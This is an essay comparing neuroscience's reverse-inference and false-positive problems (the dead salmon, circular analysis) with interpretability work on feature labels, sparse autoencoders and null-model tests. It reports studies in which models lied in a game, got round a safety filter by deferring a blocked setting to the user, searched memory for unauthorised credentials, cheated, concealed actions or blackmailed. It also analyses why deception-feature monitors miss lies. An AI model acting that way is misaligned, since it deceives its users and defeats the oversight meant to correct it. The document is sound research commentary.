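The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. If language seemed as likely as not beforehand, the probability after seeing the activity is

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

With a prior of 0.1, it is

0.191 × 0.1 / (0.191 × 0.1 + 0.085 × 0.9) ≈ 0.20

so language would still probably not be involved. Low priors are common, because researchers mostly resort to reverse inference for processes that their task was not designed to engage.

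The activity multiplies the odds by the ratio of 19.1% to 8.5%, about 2.3, which is called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. It was higher for smaller regions, at 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. The part of the brain that researchers usually call Broca's area is about as large as a 28 mm cube.

These figures depend on how the database classifies experiments. For example, people may silently name the pictures in a memory task. If the database lists that task under memory, the region will look less specific to language than it is. Poldrack considered the categories too coarse for strong conclusions and called for a more detailed classification of mental processes.

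Researchers can also use other evidence to raise the prior probability that a process is engaged. Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that dilemmas about harming someone in person engage emotion more than impersonal ones. They also found that people took longer to approve of such harm than to reject it, while the reverse was true for impersonal dilemmas. If the delay reflects an emotional conflict, it supports the same conclusion without relying on what the brain regions did in other studies.

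### Databases and decoders

Larger databases have since improved the estimates. NeuroSynth automatically collects activation coordinates and common terms from thousands of papers, so researchers can check how often a region is active across many kinds of task. Some regions are active in a great many of them, and *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* points out that activity in such a region provides little information about which mental function is engaged.

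Decoders seemed to offer a way around this problem, since a region involved in several processes may have a different pattern of activity for each. In Kamitani and Tong's 2005 study, a classifier learned to distinguish two orientations of stripes from activity in the visual cortex. When volunteers then looked at both orientations superimposed and attended to one, the classifier could predict which one.

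A classifier trained on two conditions can only choose between them, so one trained to distinguish pain from warmth will assign one of those labels even to activity from a memory task. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that most decoders work within a narrow set of tasks, with little evidence that they generalise to other laboratories, experimental designs or groups of people. Some researchers have therefore trained decoders on many studies at once, and *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* expresses the hope that this can give reverse inference a sound basis.

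In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that decoding alone doesn't solve the problem. A predictive reverse inference requires only that the activity be a reliable sign of a process, while a functional reverse inference also requires that the activity carry out the process. If one region carries out a process and always activates a second region, a decoder could predict the process perfectly from the second region, which has no part in carrying it out. Similarly, a pattern of brain activity might indicate deception well enough to serve as evidence in court without producing the intention to deceive.

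In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf also argues that classifiers pick up activity outside the process of interest and do not track causes. These objections are similar to those raised against the decoder's dictum. One study decoded reinforcement from 30% of all voxels, in nearly every major division of the brain. The settings that make a classifier most accurate can also make its weights less stable and harder to interpret biologically.

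These objections mostly don't apply to predictive inference, but it still requires activity that is specific enough to the mental state being inferred. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern of brain activity found in people who report anxiety. Observing that pattern in someone else shows that they are anxious only if other mental states do not also produce it.

### How neurons and features get their names

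Interpretability researchers commonly name a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature as follows:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the activation on each passage.
2. Select the passages with the highest activations.
3. Have a person or another language model describe what these passages have in common, and use the description as a label.

Using the label to explain the feature's later activity is the same kind of inference as inferring language from activity in Broca's area. The passages in step 2 show what inputs tend to be like when the feature is most active, in one collection of text. They do not show how often the feature is active when the concept is absent, or inactive when the concept is present.

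Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the choice of text can completely change a neuron's label. They studied the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out documents or business cards. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label that seemed well supported.

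Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 80% of 25 |
| Top activations along a random direction | 82% of 33 |
| Random sentences | 14% of 29 |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The result for random directions is the more serious problem, since nobody would expect a random direction to represent a concept. It arises because BERT places similar sentences close together in its representation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own part of the space, so the furthest sentences come from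 a different neighbourhood in each collection.

Some directions did have a broader meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. The researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets.

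*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote a particular next word, whose role should depend less on context. The passages that most activated each neuron also came from at least two kinds of text. This is a reasonable precaution, but two kinds would not have been enough to find all three meanings of neuron 221. The study also does not examine what the neurons do below their highest activations, where much of their activity may be.

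### Units that respond to mixtures

Labels also fail for units with mixed selectivity, which respond to several things at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from both brains and artificial networks. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that such units in the prefrontal cortex matter for how the brain stores information about a task. According to Hu and colleagues, a decoder could still read task details after the researchers excluded the neurons selective for individual details.

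An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron is active only when a light is red and the animal is preparing to reach left, or when the light is green and the animal is preparing to reach right. If all four combinations of colour and movement are equally common, the neuron's activity alone provides no evidence about either the colour or the movement (the Bayes factor for each is exactly 1). But someone who knows the movement can work out the colour from the neuron's activity. The situations that activate it most would include both colours and both movements, so no single label would fit.

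Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures into features with one meaning each. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but Hu and colleagues note that the result is not unique. Separately trained autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features, although each set as a whole may cover much the same directions. A label therefore describes a feature that one autoencoder learned and another might not.

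### Rare concepts and false alarms

Even an accurate label can lead to wrong conclusions about individual cases if the concept is rare. Imagine a feature labelled "deception" that is active in 90% of a model's deceptive messages and only 1% of its other messages. Its Bayes factor is 90, far higher than that of any region Poldrack examined. Suppose one message in 10,000 is deceptive. The table shows what to expect from a million messages.

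| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 9,999 |
| Feature not active | 10 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,089 messages in which the feature is active, 90 are deceptive, or 0.9%. If half of the messages used to test the feature had been deceptive, the figure would have been 99%, and the label would have seemed almost perfect. For half of the messages that activate the feature in use to be deceptive, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. Requiring a higher activation would reduce false alarms, but the feature would then miss more deceptive messages.

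*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector that faces the trade-off between catching lies and avoiding false alarms. The detector is a classifier trained on 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It caught most lies while flagging only 0.1% of honest responses, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging more than 10% of honest responses. If one response in 1,000 were a lie, about 1% of the alarms at the more sensitive setting would be correct. At the less sensitive setting, about a third would be correct, assuming the detector caught half of the lies.

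The classifier learned from examples of lies how much weight to give each feature, so its accuracy does not show that the individual labels are right. It is also unclear whether features make better detectors than the activations they come from. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes on SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B generally detected deception about as well as probes on the raw activations, or slightly worse.

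### Deception features that stay silent

A list of top activations cannot reveal inputs that fit a feature's label but fail to activate it, because the feature was active in every example on the list. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues therefore tested labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that fit the description and on no others, and found high error rates even for the labels with the highest confidence scores.

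In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for lies during which a model's deception features were inactive. They placed each language model partway through a party game as the secret leader of one side. The other players demanded to know the model's allegiance, and lying gave it the best chance of winning. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of these lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

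One possible explanation is that these features respond to text about deception. A passage from a novel about a betrayal would activate them strongly, which would explain their label, while a player's false claim to be a Liberal contains no words about deceit. Lying in the game may also differ from other lying because the rules encourage it. The study ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. If a feature misses most lies, however, its inactivity is little evidence of honesty. If a feature were active in 5% of lies and 1% of honest statements, finding it inactive would lower the odds of a lie by only 4%.

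They had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading, where overall patterns of feature activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". The difference may come from the content of a trade order, which a refusal lacks, rather than from deception.

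*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the features in a model whose activations differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. Some were active almost only under one kind of instruction, and the paper calls them "deception-associated features". This way of naming features avoids relying on text about deception, but the features might respond to the instruction itself or to any request for an unusual answer. Measuring their activity under other unusual instructions, such as a request to answer in rhyme, would help to rule out the second possibility.

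### Feature names in safety assessments

AI developers have begun to use such features to assess their own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 safety report, was Anthropic's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview relied on them more heavily.

Anthropic selected SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting a loophole) and distress. It flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a comparison set. At that threshold, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged if 50 features varied independently, so an automated system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff then reviewed the most concerning groups.

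This filtering deals with an obvious source of false alarms, but it also means the remaining examples cannot confirm the labels, because it kept transcripts partly for behaviour that looked concerning.

In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. Anthropic wrote that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". This reverse inference relies on the feature's label, and the evidence shown for the label is the text that most activates the feature and the words the feature makes more likely. That evidence fits a feature for guilt, but also one for breaking rules or for doing something that people usually apologise for.

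The system card draws a more careful conclusion about another episode, in which a safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model planned to have the user add the setting later, and features related to secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic compared these features with the output of a second tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words, which suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the second tool can invent details, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it kept Anthropic from inferring more from the feature names.

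### What steering adds

Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour can show whether the feature has an effect, which a label cannot. It can also contradict the label. Anthropic studied a case in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it was not supposed to have, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. If the feature simply promoted risky actions, strengthening it should have increased the searching. Instead, the model refused to continue more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model didn't consider searching the memory and did the task in ordinary ways.

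Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations, so that a small increase can make the action more salient while a large one triggers a refusal. In support, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But even the closest has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the feature, so less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of them.

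The effect of a feature can also vary from one situation to another. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in their game by strengthening or weakening more than 100 features related to deception. None of these changes stopped the lying, although weakening a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) also steered deception features in this model. One had the same label as a feature in the other study, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". They had the model focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes nearly every time when they suppressed the features and much less often when they amplified them.

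Berg and colleagues asked whether such claims are a form of roleplay, and the result seems to suggest that they are not. But that reading depends on the features being labeled correctly. If the features do not control lying in a game designed to produce lies, it is risky to assume that they control honesty in a conversation about consciousness. As a check, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. This tests whether the features affect answers on other topics, but, like a probe for truth, it does not separate an honest mistake from a lie. A closer comparison would use questions about the model that researchers can already answer, such as what its instructions contain.

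Emotion vectors raise the same problem. Researchers make one by comparing a model's activations on stories about characters who feel a certain emotion with its activations on other stories. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with such vectors changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and takes this to confirm that the vectors are "causally meaningful". It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which strengthening a "desperate" vector raised a model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. These results show that the vectors affect behaviour, but the "desperate" vector could have this effect even if it represents something that usually accompanies desperation.

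Peiris (2026) develops this alternative in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. Stories about desperate characters are also about characters running out of options, so the vector may represent the situation rather than the emotion. In the Mythos Preview assessment, the desperation vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. Peiris argues that this fits a change of situation as well as a change of emotion. Anthropic itself moved away from an emotional label in one analysis. Emotion vectors were active on tasks the model preferred, but their activity was related more consistently to an emotion's intensity than to its pleasantness, and Anthropic took this as a sign of engagement.

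Some of Peiris's other evidence is weaker. In one episode, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers this odd if the vectors represent emotions, but people are often satisfied with a proof when they have missed the mistake. An earlier steering result is more informative. Strengthening the desperation vector increased cheating without visible desperation in the text, while weakening the "calm" vector increased cheating and made the text agitated.

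The system card uses SAE features, but not emotion vectors, to analyse the episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors to these episodes too. If the vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, anyone who monitored only emotions would miss this behaviour. That would be useful to know, but it would not settle what the desperation vector represents when a model cheats. To test that, researchers could write stories in which some characters remain calm when they have no options left and others despair when they have plenty, then check whether the vector follows the emotion or the situation.

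## False positives and tests on untrained networks

A simple way to check a method is to use it on a system that lacks whatever the method is meant to find. Anything it then detects is a false positive, or at least needs another explanation. The best-known example from neuroscience used a dead fish, and interpretability researchers run the same check on networks with random weights.

### The dead salmon

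In 2005 Craig Bennett, a psychology researcher, bought a salmon at a market and put it in an fMRI scanner about an hour later, as part of a project to develop scanning procedures. The team had already scanned a pumpkin and a dead bird, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. Three years later Bennett reanalysed the salmon's scan while preparing a presentation about false positives.

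*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on a dead salmon. The researchers showed the salmon 15 photographs of people in social situations, with a rest after each, and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Their threshold was a p-value below 0.001, meaning a difference that large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if there were no real effect. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a very lenient threshold of 0.25.

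If m tests each have a probability α of giving a false positive, the expected number of false positives is mα. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^m

With 20 tests at the common threshold of 0.05, the expected number of false positives is one, and the chance of at least one is 64%. For the salmon, the expected number is about 8, and at least one is practically certain. The 16 found were twice the expected number, but the researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives tended to occur in clusters. Human scans involve many more tests. *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* gives the example of a standard brain template with 902,629 voxels, where a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 45,000 false positives.

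One type of correction limits the chance of getting even one false positive. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for the salmon would give 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Another type limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Bennett and colleagues tried a correction of each type. Both types make the threshold stricter, which also hides some real effects, as Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* notes.

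People began misreading the study almost at once. Some bloggers reported that the fish was still thinking, or took the result as evidence of a soul. Later writers cited it as a reason to distrust brain scans in general. Neuroskeptic objects in *Brain Scans* that the salmon illustrates only the need for a statistical correction, and that a properly analysed scan shows no activity in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the voxels as "predictive of emotional situations", but Bennett and colleagues compared photographs with rest, so their result did not concern particular emotions.

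The error was not universal in 2009. Bennett told Live Science that the poster was aimed at "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (Improbable Research, 2025) quotes a Norwegian medical journal, which says that 25% to 40% of fMRI articles reported no correction in 2009, compared with 10% three years later. The journal acknowledges that the salmon poster may not have caused the drop.

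### Selecting and testing with the same data

Researchers who correct for the number of tests can still overestimate an effect if they use the same data to choose voxels that show it and then to measure it. This favours voxels whose noise happens to resemble the effect, so the measurement comes out too high. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large the error can be in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scanner runs to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, then divided the runs into training and test sets for a decoder that would score 50% by guessing. They did the same with random numbers in place of the scans, then repeated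 both analyses using only the training runs to select voxels.

| Data | Property decoded | Voxels selected with all runs | Voxels selected without test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Object category | over 90% | about 75% |
| Brain scans | Judgement task | over 90% | chance |
| Random numbers | Either | over 90% | chance |

The decoder was trained without the test runs, as is standard, but those runs had already influenced the choice of voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular part.

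A related dispute began with a paper first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, had noticed that studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and their scores on personality or emotion scales. Such correlations seemed too high, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

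highest expected correlation = √(reliability of scale × reliability of scan)

They estimated the reliabilities at up to about 0.8 and 0.7, which would limit the measured correlation to about 0.75 even if the underlying brain activity and trait were perfectly related.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with the behavioural score and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. In a study of ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least about 0.7 to pass a threshold of 0.01, so a selected voxel will show a high correlation whether or not the relationship is real. As an example from outside neuroscience, Vul and colleagues searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature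 at a weather station in Alaska.

*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply to Vul et al., argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid way to find regions related to a trait, and that Vul et al.'s survey had asked researchers only how they plotted their data. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said that its valid points were already familiar.

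The two sides were partly answering different questions. A properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but the same data will exaggerate its size in the selected voxels. Vul and colleagues accepted the first point in principle, although they doubted that every study had corrected properly. To avoid the exaggeration, they proposed selecting voxels with half of the data and measuring the correlation with the other half.

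Researchers who study artificial networks can make the same mistake with layers, attention heads or features. If they test 50,000 SAE features for a relation to lying at a threshold of 0.001, they should expect about 50 false positives. If they then pick the best feature and report how well it separates the same lies from the same honest statements, the analysis is circular. This is usually easier to avoid in a network than in a brain, because new inputs take little time to run. The exceptions are behaviours with few confirmed examples, such as uninstructed deception.

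### Different results from the same data

Even researchers who avoid these errors can disagree. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, many teams analysed the same fMRI dataset to answer the same questions and got different results. An fMRI analysis involves many defensible choices, such as how much to smooth the images, and each can change which voxels pass a threshold.

Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.1, and two teams calculate values of 3.2 and 3.0 for the same region. One team reports activity there and the other does not, although their results are nearly identical. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend also showing results below the threshold, in fainter colours. They cite a 2023 reanalysis of the many-teams study, which included these weaker results and found that the teams' results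 were more consistent than people had realised.

The same advice applies to circuit discovery, in which researchers look for a small set of a network's parts that together carry out a task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that minor experimental choices can change which circuit researchers find. If researchers list only the parts that passed a threshold, readers can't tell whether two circuits differ greatly or only in parts that scored near the cut-off.

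### Sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests a BERT model with random weights, a direct counterpart to the fish. The experiment averaged each layer's vectors over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then tested whether the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05 without correction. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not trained on.

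The paper calls this the easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons should remove it. That is true of the correlations, but the probe's success has a different explanation. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and the average over a sentence keeps some information about which words occurred. From labelled examples, a probe can learn which of these averages go with positive sentiment. Sentiment is therefore decodable from the network, just as object categories are decodable from the retina, but this doesn't show that the network has learned to represent it.

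In this harder case, an effect is large compared with chance but not with a random network. More data and stricter thresholds would only make the researcher more confident that the information is there.

### Readable features from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported a harder problem with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described a sample of features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages had activated the feature. On this test, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

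The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one. As a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to every SAE.

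The control suggests that the random networks preserved something in the text. Suppose an input vector x is the sum of a few feature directions:

x = Dz

Here each column of D is one feature's direction, and z lists how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are present in the same amounts, so an SAE may still find them. Although real layers are not purely linear, the outputs of random nonlinear networks also looked sparse in small simulations, even when the inputs were unstructured noise. The network's design might therefore create some of the apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than structure already in the inputs.

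A random transformer is therefore only partly comparable to a dead salmon. If one of its features is active on the word "river", labeling it "river" is correct. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs might accurately describe such simple processing, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Their paper was earlier titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", while the current title emphasizes the scores.

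They also found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "river" has an entropy H of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, while in the random ones it generally stayed lower. Later layers of a trained model therefore seem to have features that go beyond single words. But entropy is not a direct measure of abstraction, since it was also high in the noise control.

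Other comparisons have separated trained networks from random ones more clearly. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated the two in one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in Heap's smallest model. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure about chess from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts tend to occur rarely, so the sparse structure in text already lines up with meaning. Important chess concepts need not be rare.

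### Testing against null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using random networks as the standard of comparison in a statistical test:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new data, and calculate it for the trained network. Call it T_obs.
2. Create B null models that lack the mechanism of interest, for example by giving the same network new random weights B times.
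3. Apply the whole method to each null model, including training a new probe, and record the score.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as T_obs, and calculate

   p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Both counts include the trained network as one of the draws. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

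With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are just enough to get below 0.05. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 null models. Alternatively, one can compare the highest score across layers in the trained network with the highest in each null model, as in the shuffling test for similarity scores.

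The paper tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks at the 5% level, meaning that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well at each layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and averaging a sentence's vectors may have hidden some of what they contained.

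For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the words themselves, and random networks preserve it. Control tasks, described earlier, deal with a related problem by changing the labels instead of the network.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's representations of their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, and randomised only the later layers. A probe could explain about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers did better, and in the final layers the difference was far larger than chance would explain. The trained embeddings already contain geographic information, so this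 comparison measures only what the later layers add.

What a test can rule out depends on the null model.

| Null model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe fits chance patterns in its examples |
| Random weights throughout | The input and the network's design are enough, without training |
| Random later layers, trained embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
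| One block with random weights | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Any other set of directions would look just as meaningful |
| Partly trained network | The result was already present earlier in training |

Some controls are useless for testing certain claims. Rotating the activations, for example, mixes the units but preserves all distances, so a linear probe does just as well afterwards. Rotation can, however, test a claim that individual units have unusually clear meanings.

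How researchers randomise the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues used Pythia's actual weights from before training, and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Models with the second kind resembled the trained models more closely, probably because their weights were of similar size. If a null model differs from the trained network in something as basic as weight size, the trained network can look special for reasons unrelated to the mechanism under study.

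A higher score on a trained network than on a random one is evidence that training contributed to the result, but the trained network may still not use the information. An equal or lower score doesn't show that the information is unused either, because a trained model might rely heavily on word identities, which a random network also preserves.

### How far researchers use these tests

The idea is older than the current dispute about SAEs. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. By then, researchers were also comparing probes with random embeddings. For circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names a 2024 study by Claudia Shi and colleagues as the closest existing practice to its proposal. Researchers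 have since extended the idea to other kinds of baseline, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs do better than random ones.

Several studies discussed earlier follow part of the advice. Tang's comparison with untrained language models and Elazar's with the removal of random directions, for example, each address one alternative explanation. Such controls are less developed for feature labels in safety assessments. Anthropic's threshold for flagging transcripts shows whether a feature is unusually active, but not whether its label describes something the model learned.

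*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That is reasonable if someone tests a label found by exploration before others rely on it. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes almost no compute, but a full test of an SAE requires training a new one on every null model. Neuroimaging researchers had an easier remedy in 2009 because all the major fMRI software packages already included the corrections that made the salmon's activity disappear.

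## What full access to internal states settles

Researchers can read, copy and change every number in a language model, so they can make a hundred randomized copies of it. Nobody can do this with a brain. If poor access caused most of neuroscience's false conclusions, interpretability researchers should be able to avoid most of them.

### What complete access removes

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the advantages of studying artificial networks in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and they can return to the same units for more data. They also have all the weights, whereas a map of a brain's wiring would show which neurons connect but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Because anyone with a network's files can study the same units,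 one group can build on another's work. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and no other laboratory can study it.

Image networks are also easier to study because most of them apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so each detector has many copies and a researcher needs to understand only one. Olah puts the number of distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

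Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using full access to a network's internal states to find out which of neuroscience's methods work. A researcher uses a method to form a hypothesis about how the network does its task, then runs whatever experiment would best test it, which is often impossible in a brain. If the prediction fails, the method has produced "a possible narrative, but not an accurate one".

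Several of the failures described earlier came from limits that artificial networks don't have. Researchers could not tell from scans of the macaque face areas whose face a monkey saw, because each voxel averaged cells with different preferences. In an artificial network they can record each unit separately, which would also settle whether a decoder for orientation uses fine detail or a coarse map. Ablation changes only the units a researcher chooses, unlike strokes and drugs, which affect other tissue. The zebra finches' brains adjusted within days of losing Nif. An ablated network also compensates, but within a single forward pass, and researchers can measure the compensation in every later layer. Neuropsychologists had to wait for patients with unusual injuries, but Roll and colleagues could make 2,528 lesions of their own choosing.

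Full access also helps researchers tell whether a network uses the information they can decode from it, since they can change that information and see what happens. Lindsay notes that neuroscientists often attribute puzzling results to inputs from a region they did not record, or to a change in the animal's state. With a network, they would have all the data, so if they still could not explain a result, they would have to accept that, in Lindsay's words, "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

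Some of these advantages shrink as networks grow. Training a small network a hundred times is easy, but retraining a large language model even once is very expensive. Other advantages depend on how researchers interpret the new experiments. Olah recommends feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts an image until it strongly activates a unit. Everything in the image is there because it increased the unit's activation, so the method should distinguish a dog-head detector from an ear detector. But Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Geirhos and others as evidence that such images can be convincing and still have little to do with the computation they are meant to explain.

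### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods, given complete data, would recover any of the organisation of a chip that engineers already understand. The chip, the MOS 6502, powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

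Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record the state of every transistor and wire. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

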